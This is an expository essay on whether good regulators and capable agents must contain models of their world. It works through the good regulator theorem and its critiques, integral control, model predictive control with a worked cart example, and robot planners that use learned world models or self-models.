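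The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck reading the 1970 paper because it uses basic notation in non-standard ways and doesn't state its hypotheses and conclusion clearly. He gave up and proved what he thought the theorem should be. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that even on its own terms the theorem covers only some good regulators. Conant and Ashby had already acknowledged that an optimal regulator that randomises needlessly is not a map, so it is not a model in their sense.

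Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, thought Conant and Ashby's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a mathematics paper. His main technical complaint is that they describe one problem and solve another. They describe a disturbance that affects both the system and the regulator, and the regulator has to act on whatever information reaches it, but in their proof the regulator's action depends directly on the system's state, s. A regulator that receives s doesn't need to model anything to make its action depend on s, since it could output s unchanged and still count as a model under the theorem.

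Wentworth's smaller repair gives the regulator evidence about the state instead of the state itself, and changes the goal from low entropy to high expected utility. The best regulator that avoids needless variation then takes the same action for any two pieces of evidence that support the same probabilities for the states. It therefore behaves as if it worked out those probabilities and acted on them alone, though a table from evidence to actions could produce the same behaviour without working anything out. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* contains a matching proof for entropy and a warning that all these theorems are about behaviour and establish nothing about internal structure beyond what the behaviour requires.

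His larger repair does force the regulator to store something, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions, as measured by expected utility.
- Information arrives in two parts, X and later Y, and the regulator must keep what it needs from X until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so it keeps as little as it can without deciding any worse.
- Y can change the decision in enough ways. Whenever two values of X support different probabilities for the states, there is some Y for which different actions are best.

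The regulator must then store something equivalent to the probabilities of the states given X. Suppose a woman looks at the sky in the morning, and at noon somebody offers her a ticket that pays £1 if it rains, at a price she learns only then. Her best policy is to buy if the probability of rain is higher than the price in pounds. If rain is 60 percent likely given one sky and 70 percent likely given another, she has to remember which she saw, because the price may be 65p. If rain is 70 percent likely given either of two skies, she doesn't need to remember which she saw, because her decision would be the same at every price. So she has to store the probability of rain and nothing else. If the price were always 50p, she would only need to remember whether rain was more likely than not.

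This is a model in a much more ordinary sense than Conant and Ashby's. The stored probability describes only the weather and would be the same whatever the woman could do about it, so the model isn't yet M. The theorem also doesn't cover how she gets from the probability and the price to a purchase.

### An integrator that models the disturbance

Control engineers have a more exact theorem, the internal model principle of Francis and Wonham (1976). According to Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, it is the rigorous result that fills a place similar to Conant and Ashby's in modern control theory. A small example shows what it requires. Let the plant be

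dx/dt = −x + u + d

where x is the error, u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance that the controller can't measure. With d = 1 and no control, x settles at 1. A proportional controller pushes back with a force proportional to the error, say u = −9x. Then dx/dt = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. Replacing the 9 with 99 brings it down to 0.01, but no number removes it altogether, because when x is zero this controller does nothing and the disturbance pushes x away again.

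Now add an integrator, a quantity w that accumulates the error:

u = −9x − w, with dw/dt = 9x

As long as x is positive, w keeps growing, so the system can settle only where x = 0. There the plant equation gives w = 1, so the controller's output exactly cancels the disturbance even though the error is zero.

The integrator is a model of the disturbance. A constant disturbance obeys dd/dt = 0, and when the error is zero the integrator obeys the same equation, dw/dt = 0. The controller therefore contains a working copy of the process that generates the disturbance, and w ends up equal to d. It does not contain a copy of the plant, and it would still bring the error to zero if the plant were dx/dt = −3x + u + d.

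If the disturbance is sin t, the integrator is the wrong model, and the error keeps swinging between about −0.08 and 0.08. Proportional control alone does almost as well, with a swing between −0.1 and 0.1. To remove the error, the controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency as the disturbance.

Francis and Wonham's principle is that exact regulation against a whole class of signals requires such a copy. The principle applies when the plant is linear and does not change with time, a linear process generates the disturbances and any moving target, and one controller must keep working even if the plant differs slightly from the one its designer assumed. Ruffini notes that no equally complete result exists for nonlinear plants. He also applies the principle to the common on/off thermostat, which has no integrator and so cycles around its setting without ever holding it exactly. Conant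 and Ashby's remark about error control remains true in a sense, since x has to leave zero before w can start to grow.

Craik would probably have accepted the integrator as a model, because it shares a structure with the process it represents, as Kelvin's pulleys do with the tide. It also predicts in a weak sense, since it acts as if the disturbance will stay constant.

### Beliefs that an observer ascribes

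Artificial-life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model, which seems to count against any theorem that says a good regulator must have one. Virgo and colleagues answer that every successful regulator does have a model, if we count models that an observer attributes to it, including trivial ones.

In their theory, each of an agent's internal states determines an action, and the sensor reading that follows determines the next state. The observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once they are in it. The observer can then interpret each internal state x as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with x in the collection.

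A crude thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. After each step, the thermostat turns the heating on if the room is at 19 °C or below and off if it is at 20 °C or above. The observer counts 18 to 21 °C as good. The largest set of good combinations that the thermostat and the room never leave consists of "on" with 18, 19 or 20 °C and "off" with 19, 20 or 21 °C. The "on" state therefore counts as a belief that the room is between 18 and 20 °C.

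The beliefs also change as they should. If a room is between 18 and 20 °C, a step of heating brings it to between 19 and 21 °C. If the sensor then shows 20 °C or more, the room must be at 20 or 21 °C. The thermostat switches to "off", where its belief is "19 to 21 °C", which is less precise than the evidence allows but consistent with it. Virgo and colleagues permit this kind of forgetting. They prove that, for any good regulator, an observer can find beliefs that update in this way and always imply that the agent is succeeding.

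The observer could also attribute other beliefs to the same thermostat. If the observer picked a smaller collection, in which the room is at 19 °C whenever the heating is on and at 20 °C whenever it is off, the thermostat would count as believing in one exact temperature or the other. Nothing in its circuit makes this interpretation better than the vaguer one. Virgo and colleagues accept that the model belongs to the observer as much as to the agent, but they insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

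Their theorem requires only that the agent and the environment be deterministic and change in discrete steps. The agent doesn't have to see the whole environment, and the good combinations may concern the agent's own condition, like the positions of the homeostat's magnets. The theorem is so general that it applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so the observer must ascribe to it one belief that never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change as she finds clues and talks to witnesses. Virgo and colleagues place most interesting agents between the two, but don't yet have a way to measure how far from trivial a model is.

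They borrow Anil Seth and Manos Tsakiris's distinction between being a model and having one. Conant and Ashby's regulator is a model because its actions mirror the system's states. An agent has a model if its internal states represent something about the environment, as the thermostat's do once an observer interprets them as beliefs.

### Inferring a model from behaviour

Ruffini returns to Conant and Ashby's idea that good regulation makes outcomes less varied, but measures variety in a different way. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a record is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. Take the record of a world's behaviour with the regulator switched off and again with it switched on, and let Δ be the drop in K. The regulator counts as good if Δ is positive. It contains a model if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest description of the world, by some number of bits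 I. Ruffini proves that, given the regulated record, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator is at most

C × 2^(I − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the regulator saves 100 bits, a pair that shares only 80 bits has a probability of at most about a millionth of C.

This result concerns which explanations deserve belief, assuming that shorter programs are more probable. Ruffini says that the regulator only behaves as if it had an objective and a planner, and that a simple record by itself proves nothing. The shut valve is still a problem for him. Its program is only a few bits long, so it can't share more than a few bits of information with any world, yet it can turn a record thousands of bits long into a row of zeros. The bound makes this combination look extremely improbable, but much of that improbability comes from the complicated world, which is improbable under the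 starting assumption whatever regulates it. Someone who has seen the unregulated record already knows that the world is complicated, so for them a large Δ is much weaker evidence of a model than the formula suggests.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue that an agent competent at enough goals with several steps must have a world model, by which they mean an approximation to the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. The term is often used more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also applies it to video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues' world model is the closest in any of these theorems to M in the formula,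 because it takes an action as an input and returns a prediction.

They show how to recover P by offering the agent goals and watching what it does. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens with some probability on each push. An experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can satisfy in two ways. It can press a green button and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or press a red button and then have it open more than k times. If the door opens on 30 percent of pushes, it has a 38 percent chance of opening at most twice in ten pushes and a 65 percent chance of opening at most three times. A competent robot therefore presses red when k is 2 and green when k is 3. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens on about three pushes in ten.

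The general result assumes a world with finitely many states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, the probabilities never change and there are at least two actions. The agent sees the state fully and does not randomise. Whatever goal it receives, up to a sequence of n subgoals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The estimate P̂ that comes out of the procedure then satisfies

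|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and at most 0.07 when n is 101. An accurate model can therefore be recovered even from an agent that succeeds less often, if its goals are long enough. But for a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound at n = 101 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may be competent without knowing whether the event ever happens.

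Short-sighted agents are also an exception. An agent that is competent only at goals settled by its next action needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. A robot whose goal is to have the door open immediately will push if pushing is more likely to work than waiting, whether a push works nine times in ten or twice in ten. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover an informative estimate of P from the behaviour of such an agent, even if it always acts optimally.

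Later work relaxes the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and agents that see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, it requires δ to be less than one half. Such a limit makes sense, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red buttons and then did its best would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success without knowing anything about the door. The paper also needs far fewer goals than the original theorem assumes. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) handles partly hidden worlds differently, by returning the agent to its starting point so that it can be put in similar situations repeatedly.

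### Having a model and using it to compare options

The verbs "contain" in the title of Richens and colleagues' paper and "need" in the title of its conference version, *General agents need world models*, suggest a component inside the agent that makes predictions. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour carries enough information for someone else to construct a model. They define a world model as something an agent can use to plan, but their proof doesn't depend on whether the agent plans with one.

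In the earlier disturbance example, where z = s + r, two different machines could follow the rule r = −s. The table machine looks up s in a three-row table and takes the action listed there. The predicting machine calculates s + r for each of its three actions, scores each result by its distance from zero, and takes the action whose result is closest. The predicting machine has an M, a U and a set of options, so it fits the formula exactly. The table machine has none of these, but Conant and Ashby's theorem applies equally to both machines because they have the same p(r | s).

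If the owner decides that the outcome should be 1 instead of 0, she can change one number in the predicting machine's objective. It will then respond to s = 1 with r = 0 and to s = 0 with r = 1. For s = −1 it will use r = 1, which is the best it can do. For the table machine, somebody has to work out a new table.

A larger table, with a row for every disturbance and every target, would match the predicting machine here too. Similarly, a table that listed a good action for every history and every goal would satisfy Richens and colleagues' theorem, and their procedure would recover as good a model from it as from an agent that plans. Such a table would be enormous, so there is good practical reason to expect a capable agent to compute its answers, but the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that looks them up.

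An experimenter has to look inside an agent or interfere with it to find out whether it compares options using a model. Suppose a fault makes the predicting machine predict a result of 5 from r = −1 when s = 1. It will then take r = 0, because the predicted result of that action is now the closest to zero. The table machine makes no predictions that a fault could alter.

The controller with the integrator falls between the two. If an experimenter changes w, the controller's next action changes, so the controller uses its model of the disturbance. But w feeds directly into u, and the controller never computes what x would be under any other u.

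## A predictive controller: scoring sequences of future actions

Model predictive control is the engineering method that most clearly fits the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)). At regular intervals, the controller predicts where various sequences of future actions would lead, scores the predictions with a cost function, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Then it starts again from a new measurement. The program that chose set points for the house in Indiana works this way, as do controllers in refineries and on some robot arms. It is simpler to start with an older device, the Smith predictor, which runs a model of the plant but doesn't compare options.

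### Acting before the measurement arrives

The engineer Otto J. M. Smith invented his predictor in 1957 for systems that respond late, such as a shower with a long pipe between the mixing valve and the shower head. Suppose the water takes three time steps to travel through the pipe, the shower is running at 20 °C, and the bather wants 40 °C. At each step she changes the temperature at the valve by half the error she feels. Without the delay this would work well, taking the valve to 30 °C, then 35, then 37.5. With the delay, she still feels 20 °C after the first turn, so she keeps turning the valve up, through 30, 40, 50 and 60 °C to 65 °C, before the water reaching her is too hot. She then turns it down for too long, as far as 10 °C, and each swing is larger than the last.

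A Smith predictor doesn't wait for the water. It reacts to the temperature at the valve now, which it gets from a model. Let m(t) be the model's valve temperature and y(t) the temperature the bather feels. The predictor calculates the error as

e(t) = 40 − [m(t) + y(t) − m(t − 3)]

If the model is right, y(t) equals m(t − 3), so the last two terms cancel, and the valve goes to 30, 35 and 37.5 °C as if there were no pipe. The water at the shower head follows the same path three steps later. The last two terms matter when the model is wrong. If the pipe loses two degrees, their difference settles at −2, and the valve ends up at 42 °C, so the water reaches the bather at 40 °C.

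The Smith predictor predicts the result of turns that the controller has already made, while the water is still on its way. It doesn't predict what a larger or smaller next turn would do, because the next turn is always half of e(t). So it uses an internal model constantly but has no set of options.

### Best moves for a refinery

The theory of choosing whole sequences of actions by their cost came from Rudolf Kalman's work in the early 1960s. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe the kind of controller that came out of it. For a plant with one state x, measured from its desired value, and one input u, the controller minimises the expected value of

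J = Σ (Q x² + R u²)

where the sum runs over all future steps, and Q and R set the price of error and of effort. If the plant is linear and the noise is Gaussian, the best policy has a simple form. The controller estimates the state from its measurements and multiplies the estimate by a fixed number.

This worked well in aerospace but had little effect on refineries and chemical plants. Qin and Badgwell give several reasons, including that plant engineers either had not heard of the theory or thought it impractical. The theory also did not include constraints, such as a valve that can't open beyond 100 percent. This was a serious omission because the most profitable way to run a plant often means running it at several of its limits at once.

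Engineers in industry therefore developed a method that solves a new optimisation problem at every step, with the constraints included. Jacques Richalet and his colleagues in France described their first applications in 1976 and gave a fuller account in a 1978 paper. Shell Oil had independently begun using its own version in 1973, and two of its engineers, Cutler and Ramaker, presented it in 1979 and 1980. Propoi had already described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus suggested computing a whole course of action very quickly, using the first part, and then measuring and computing again. But industry got the method to work on real plants, and it had more than 4,500 applications by about 2000.

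Richalet's group reported savings of $150,000 a year from one distillation column and $220,000 a year in energy from two columns in a PVC plant. They pointed out that steadier control saves money mainly by letting operators run closer to a limit. If a temperature must stay below 500 °C, operators have to aim for 495 when it varies by 5 degrees, but can aim for 499 when it varies by only 1 degree.

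Shell's engineers predicted the plant's behaviour from its response to a single change. Suppose that opening a valve by one unit raises the output by 0.4 after one step, 0.7 after two, 0.9 after three and 1 from then on. If the controller opens the valve by 2 units now and closes it by 1 at the next step, the predicted rise is the sum of the two responses: 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, and then 1. The controller scores the sequence by adding up the squared errors and a penalty on the moves, and lower scores are better. The penalty makes the controller less aggressive and also helps when the model is a little wrong.

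Since each prediction is a weighted sum of the moves, ordinary least squares gives the best moves directly. Shell's engineers could do most of this calculation in advance and store only the part that gives the first move, because the controller never uses the later ones. When it runs, the controller predicts the errors that would follow if it made no more moves, multiplies them by the stored numbers, and adds up the results. The total is the first move of the best sequence, but the controller doesn't compare that sequence with any other as it runs, because the comparison was already made in the algebra done beforehand.

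According to Qin and Badgwell, Shell's engineers Prett and Gillette handled constraints by adding an equation whenever a predicted valve position came close to its limit. There was no way to tell in advance when that would happen, so the controller had to recalculate the best moves at every step.

### Four steps of planning for a cart

A small example shows the whole method. A cart stands at −3 on a track, at rest, and should be at 0. At each step the controller gives it a push u of −1, 0 or +1. The push changes the velocity v, and the new velocity then changes the position x:

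v′ = v + u

x′ = x + v′

The cost is the sum of the squares of the next four positions. At every step of time the controller does the following.

1. It estimates the state, which here is the cart's position and velocity. Sensors are noisy, so the controller usually corrects its own last prediction by part of the difference from the new reading. If it predicted a position of −1, the sensor reads −1.4 and the part is one half, the estimate is −1.2.
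2. It proposes sequences of pushes. With three possible pushes at each of four steps, there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.
3. It runs the model four times for each sequence, to predict four positions.
4. It scores each sequence by its cost.
5. It applies the first push of the cheapest sequence, discards the rest, and returns to the estimate.

| Pushes | Predicted positions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, −1 | −2, −1, 0, 0 | 5 |
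| +1, +1, −1, −1 | −2, 0, 1, 1 | 6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | −3, −3, −3, −3 | 36 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1 | −4, −6, −9, −13 | 302 |

The best of the 81 sequences is a push, two steps of rolling, and a push back that stops the cart at 0. A controller that predicts only one step ahead produces the second row of the table. It starts with the same push. At the second step, another +1 would take the cart to 0, at a cost of 0, while letting it roll would take it to −1, at a cost of 1, so the controller pushes again. The cart then reaches 0 with a velocity of 2, which a single push back can't stop, and it overshoots to 1. The four-step controller avoids this because its predictions include what happens after the cart reaches 0.

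Now suppose the cart reaches −2 after the first push, as predicted, but then stalls, so that its velocity is 0 instead of 1. The next push in the old plan is 0. If the controller followed that plan to the end, the cart would stay at −2 for two steps, and then the push meant to stop it would send it back to −3. Replanning from the new state gives +1, 0, −1, 0, which takes the cart to −1 and then to 0, where it stays. The controller has to estimate velocity to detect the stall immediately, because the position matches the prediction. If it relied on position alone, it would not detect the stall until a step later.

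### Where the candidate plans come from

The cart has only 81 possible sequences, so its controller can list them all. The number grows exponentially with the horizon. Ten steps give 59,049 sequences, and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Listing is still practical for some fast electronic devices. A switching power converter has only a few switch positions, so its controller can predict the result of each one and use the one with the best result.

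If actions can take any value in a range, engineers cannot list them all, so they use numerical optimisation. Suppose the cart can receive any push between −1 and +1. An optimiser starts with some sequence, calculates which small changes to the pushes would lower the cost, makes them, and repeats this until no permitted change lowers it further. The result is +1, +0.6, −1, −0.8, which takes the cart to −2, −0.4, 0.2 and 0, at a cost of 4.2. Because the cost function is shaped like a bowl, a sequence that no small change can improve is the best one. The optimiser therefore finds the best sequence while scoring very few of the infinitely many alternatives. It would be odd to say that it considered the others, although its result depends on what they would cost.

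A more complicated cost function may have many local minima, and an optimiser that only moves downhill can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Many robot planners therefore sample at random and refine the samples, using the cross-entropy method that Rubinstein introduced in 1997. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) describes a typical version. The planner draws 300 sequences of actions from a bell-shaped distribution, predicts the outcome of each, scores it, and keeps the best 10 sequences. It then shifts and narrows the distribution to fit those 10 and repeats the process. After 15 rounds, or 4,500 predictions, it carries out the first action of the best sequence.

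*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) plans robot arm movements with a variant of this method that returns the mean of the final distribution. The arm may therefore make a movement that the planner never scored, although it scored many similar ones. This is usually harmless because the samples lie close together by the last round. But if half of the best samples passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average would go into the obstacle.

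Where an agent's options come from depends on the method. The cart's controller has the clearest set of options, since it predicts and scores each of the 81 sequences separately. A sampler has options in the same sense, but it evaluates only a few of them, selected partly by chance. The word "option" fits least well with an optimiser, such as the one in the Indiana house.

### Wrong models and short horizons

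Replanning corrects for a surprise that happens once, like the stall, but not for a model that is wrong in the same way every time. Suppose the cart stands on a conveyor belt that carries it back by 1 at each step, the model leaves out the belt, and the controller reads the velocity from the cart's wheels. After pushes of +1, +1 and −1, the cart is at −2 and moving forward at 1 relative to the belt, so it is standing still relative to the ground. The controller predicts that with no push the cart will roll to −1 and then to 0, where the controller can stop it. It therefore gives no push, and the cart stays at −2. The controller repeats this prediction at every step for as long as the belt runs, so the cart never moves from −2.

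The controller can correct this by adding its last prediction error to its next prediction. The cart ended up 1 behind its predicted position, so the controller now includes a drift of −1 in its model. It pushes with +1, which brings the cart to −1, lets the cart roll to 0, and then pushes with −1, which keeps it there. The controller now contains a copy of the constant disturbance, much as the integrator did in the discussion of whether a good regulator must contain a model.

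Searching can also amplify a model's errors. A planner picks the candidate with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick candidates whose predictions are too favorable. Trying more candidates gives it more chances to find one of these. Assran and colleagues limit each arm movement to about 13 cm because larger movements were uncommon in their model's training data, and its predictions for them are less reliable.

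A short horizon causes trouble when the bad effects of an action come late. Suppose the cart's controller predicts only two steps ahead. After the first push, pushing again (positions 0, 1) and letting the cart roll (positions −1, 0) both have a penalty of 1, so the controller may choose either, and pushing again overshoots. With three steps, the penalties are 2 and 1, so it lets the cart roll. Three steps are enough here because they include the braking. But a longer horizon isn't always better, because the search grows and errors accumulate as each prediction starts from the one before.

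### A cart that keeps putting off its push

The cost function can do more damage than either of these. Suppose somebody cares only about where the cart ends up, and scores a sequence by the square of the fourth position plus 0.1 for each push. The lowest-cost sequence is then 0, +1, 0, 0. The cart waits for one step, starts rolling, and passes through 0 at the fourth step, for a total cost of 0.1. Every other sequence that ends at 0 needs at least two pushes.

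The controller applies the first action, which is to wait. The cart is still at rest at −3, so the controller finds the same best sequence and waits again. It never pushes the cart, even though its model of the cart is perfect, its search is exhaustive, and at every step it has a plan that would bring the cart to 0 in four steps.

Engineers want a guarantee that this won't happen. The usual argument supposes that the best plan has to end with the cart at rest at its target. Let V be the cost of that plan, and let c be the cost of its first step. After the controller carries out that step, if the prediction was right, it can still follow the rest of the old plan and then do nothing for one step, at a total cost of V − c. The new best plan can't have a higher cost than that. So V falls at every step by at least the cost of the step just taken, and since V can't go below zero, the step costs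 must shrink toward zero. With the original cost function, V goes from 5 to 1 after the first step and to 0 after the second.

This argument holds only if the model is accurate, the horizon is long enough to reach the target and stop there, the search does at least as well as the old plan, and the cost function penalises every step spent away from the target. The waiting cart fails the last condition, because standing at −3 adds no cost as long as the fourth predicted position is 0. Its plan also ends with the cart still moving. An infinite horizon can also give a guarantee. Qin and Badgwell note that Kalman's controller, which sums cost over an infinite horizon, will stabilise any reasonable linear plant if its model is perfect. Real models are never perfect, so in practice a guarantee also requires a limit on the model's error.

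### Robot arms that plan with a learned model

Few of these conditions clearly hold for a robot arm that handles cups. Its controller has to predict what a camera will show after each movement. Nobody can write that prediction as a line of arithmetic, so researchers train a network to make it. Assran and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained two networks in sequence. The first, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of internet video to turn images into large arrays of numbers and to predict the arrays for missing parts of a video. The second, V-JEPA 2-AC, learned from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It takes the current array, the position of the gripper and a proposed movement, and predicts the array a quarter of a second later. The movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for the change in orientation, and one for the gripper.

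The goal is a photograph of the desired final scene, which the network also turns into an array. The planner scores a movement by the total difference between the predicted array and the photograph's array, and a smaller difference is better. At each step it draws 800 movements, refines them over 10 rounds, and carries out the result, which takes 16 seconds of computing on one graphics processor. Another planner, built on a model that generates video, took 4 minutes to try a tenth as many movements.

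The tests took place in two laboratories that do not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. The arm always reached the place in the photograph. It grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and a box in 25 percent, and moved a cup to a new place in 80 percent and a box in 65 percent. Moving a cup includes grasping it, so the higher success rate for moving it is probably due to the small number of trials, only 20 per task. The model also had to infer the direction of the arm's coordinate axes from a single camera image, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

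The planner looked only one step ahead. It managed to move objects because the researchers gave it three photographs: one of the object in the gripper, one of it near its destination, and one of it in place. The planner worked toward each for a fixed number of steps. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) tested the same kind of planner with only a photograph of the final scene, and it failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. According to the paper, the arm must first make movements that leave the scene looking less like the photograph, but the planner takes whatever shortcut reduces the difference immediately. The one-step cart made the same mistake in an easier setting.

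The hierarchical planner adds a second model that predicts over longer intervals. Each action in this model is a summary of a stretch of movement, made of four numbers. The planner searches for a few summaries that lead to the final photograph, then gives the first scene it has predicted along the way to the ordinary planner as a target. It repeats this process after every step. With a single photograph, it moved the cup in 70 percent of trials and the box in 60 percent. The agent predicts the intermediate targets that people had supplied to V-JEPA 2-AC, but a person still supplies the final photograph.

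Better predictions also help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models of the V-JEPA kind, with 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on data from 12 kinds of robot. In one simulated task, a kitchen appliance stood between the gripper and its target, so the arm had to go around it. At first the larger models were often no better than the smaller ones. The researchers then trained the models to predict ten steps in a row instead of two, and performance rose steadily with the computing used in training. The smallest models still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. On a real arm with one photograph, the largest model succeeded in 67 percent of trials at grasping, 50 percent at lifting and 27 percent at moving an object to a new place.

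| Planner | Photographs given | Success at moving an object |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran and colleagues | Three | Cup 80%, box 65% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | One | Cup 0%, box 0% |
| Two-level planner, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | One | Cup 70%, box 60% |
| Largest RoboJEPA model, Zholus and colleagues | One | 27% |

The objects and set-ups differ between studies, so only the two middle rows make a fair comparison. Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, without predicting or comparing their results. It moved objects in 53 percent of trials, about twice as often as their planner, but never managed to lift one. They suspect the reason is that the verb "lift" is rare in its training data, which consists mostly of examples of moving objects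 from place to place. The difference between the two systems resembles that between the table machine and the predicting machine, which could take on a new objective without a new table. The comparison isn't exact, since π0.5 received text and the planner received a photograph.

*DexLatentWorld* (Mohan, Huang and Potamias, 2026) describes a still newer planner, which searches over motions instead of robot commands. Its model represents a scene as thousands of points and predicts how each will move over the next second. The planner's options are short codes for patterns of motion, which the model learned from recordings of human hands and from copies of the same motions on eight robot hands. After the planner finds a good sequence of codes, a separate routine calculates the joint angles that would make the robot's hand follow the predicted points. In tests on a real robot hand that was not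 used in training, the planner succeeded in 43 of 50 trials. It pushed a tissue box in all ten attempts, but grasped and lifted a cup in only seven.

Mohan and colleagues also checked that the predictions depend on the action. With the right codes, the model's average error for the moving points of a hand was 8 mm. With every code set to zero, the error was 53 mm, the same as if the model had predicted no motion. With codes from unrelated recordings, it was 75 mm. A model that just continued the motion most common in its training data would have had about the same error in all three cases, so it would have been useless for comparing options.

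### The controller's own future moves

A predictive controller models itself in a limited sense, because its own later actions are variables in its prediction. When the cart's controller predicts that the cart will be at rest at 0 after four steps, it is predicting both how the track will affect the cart and what it will do itself. The Smith predictor's model also includes the controller's actions, but only past ones.

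The controller sets its future moves to whatever values give the lowest cost, rather than predicting them the way it predicts the cart's motion. It does this as if it were going to carry out the whole plan, like the program in the Indiana house. With the original cost function this makes no difference, because each new calculation confirms the old plan unless something unexpected happens. But the waiting cart's controller predicts at every step that it will push at the next one, and it is wrong every time. The error lies in whatever model it has of itself, since its model of the cart is correct on this point.

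Suppose that, just once, the controller predicted what its usual calculation would choose at each later step, instead of assuming that it could fix those moves now. It would find that if it waits now, it will keep waiting, and the cart will still be at −3 after four steps. If it pushes once now, the cart will be at −2 and rolling, and the usual calculation will let it roll to −1 and then to 0, and brake it there. Correctly predicting its own later choices would therefore change what it chooses now, and the cart would reach its target without any change to the model of the track or the cost function.

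## A robot that learns a model of its own body

The cart's controller was wrong about its own next move, but its designers had given it an exact model of the cart. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported in *Science* on a four-legged robot from Cornell University that had to work out its own shape. It had eight motorised joints, each with a sensor, and two sensors for the tilt of its body. The researchers programmed in the number of its limb parts, eight, but not their lengths or how they were attached.

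The robot went through the following cycle.

1. It moved its joints to certain angles and recorded how its body tilted. The first movement was random.
2. It searched for 15 self-models, each a simulated body that would have tilted in the same way if it had made the same movements.
3. It searched for a new movement on which the 15 models disagreed most about the resulting tilt.
4. It made that movement, added the result to its record and went back to improving the models.
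5. After 16 movements, it took the most accurate model and searched for a way of moving that would carry the simulated body forward. Then it tried that gait on the floor.

According to Scientific American's *Resilient Robot Hobbles Along, Even if Injured*, each movement took five seconds and the researchers left 20 minutes between movements. The robot therefore needed about five hours to learn its shape but moved for less than a minute and a half of that time.

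The robot could not list all the bodies it might have. Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in *Automated Synthesis of Body Schema using Multiple Sensor Modalities*, describe an earlier experiment in which each model was a table with a row for each of the eight parts. Each row recorded the part's length, which earlier part it was attached to and on which of four sides, and which of six ways its hinge turned. Even without the lengths, there are about 4.4 × 10¹⁵ such tables, though many describe the same body. The program started with random tables, made altered copies, and kept those whose simulated sensor readings were closer to the real ones. It scored each table by its worst error on any test so far, so doing well on other tests couldn't make up for failing one.

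The robot started with some knowledge of itself. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (2020), a review, points out that the robot searched within a "world and body model" that engineers had supplied. It could discover that a part was attached to its left side, but it already had a simulator in which parts were rigid and had weight.

### The most divisive test

Suppose the robot has three candidate models. In model A all four legs have their full length, in B the right leg is short, and in C the left leg is short. The table gives the tilt each model predicts in two tests. Positive values mean a lean to the left.

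| Test | Model A | Model B | Model C | Variance of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push down with the right leg | 12° | 6° | 12° | 8 |
| Push down with the left and right legs | 0° | −6° | 6° | 24 |

Suppose also that the three models are equally probable and the tilt sensor is accurate to a degree or two. If the robot pushes down with its right leg and tilts by 6°, only B fits the result. If it tilts by 12°, which is twice as likely, A and C both fit, and the robot needs another test. If it pushes down with both legs, only one model will fit, whatever the result. The robot starts with log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of uncertainty about its body. The right-leg test removes 0.92 bits on average, and the two-leg test removes all 1.58.

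Pushing down with the front leg wouldn't help the robot find out which of its side legs was short, because all three models predict the same tilt and would all be right.

Disagreement is only a rough measure of how much the robot can learn from a test. If the models predicted 0°, 0° and 30° for another test, the variance would be 200, much higher than for the two-leg test, but the result could not distinguish A from B. Early on, usually no candidate is right, so the robot can't find its true shape by elimination, but the surprising result gives the search new data to fit.

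### Moving to learn and moving to get somewhere

The robot chooses between tests and later between gaits, and it scores the two kinds of option differently. It scores a gait by how far forward the best model predicts that it will go, so the choice of a gait fits the formula a* = argmax U(M(s, a)). For a test, the rule is

a* = argmax D(M₁(s, a), …, M₁₅(s, a))

where M₁ to M₁₅ are the candidate models and D measures how much their predictions differ. No single predicted tilt is better or worse than another, so a robot with only one model of itself could not score a test in this way. The method came from Bongard and Lipson (2005), in *Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests*, who designed it for hidden systems of many kinds. Their tests also had two possible purposes, to extract information from the system or to make it do something desirable.

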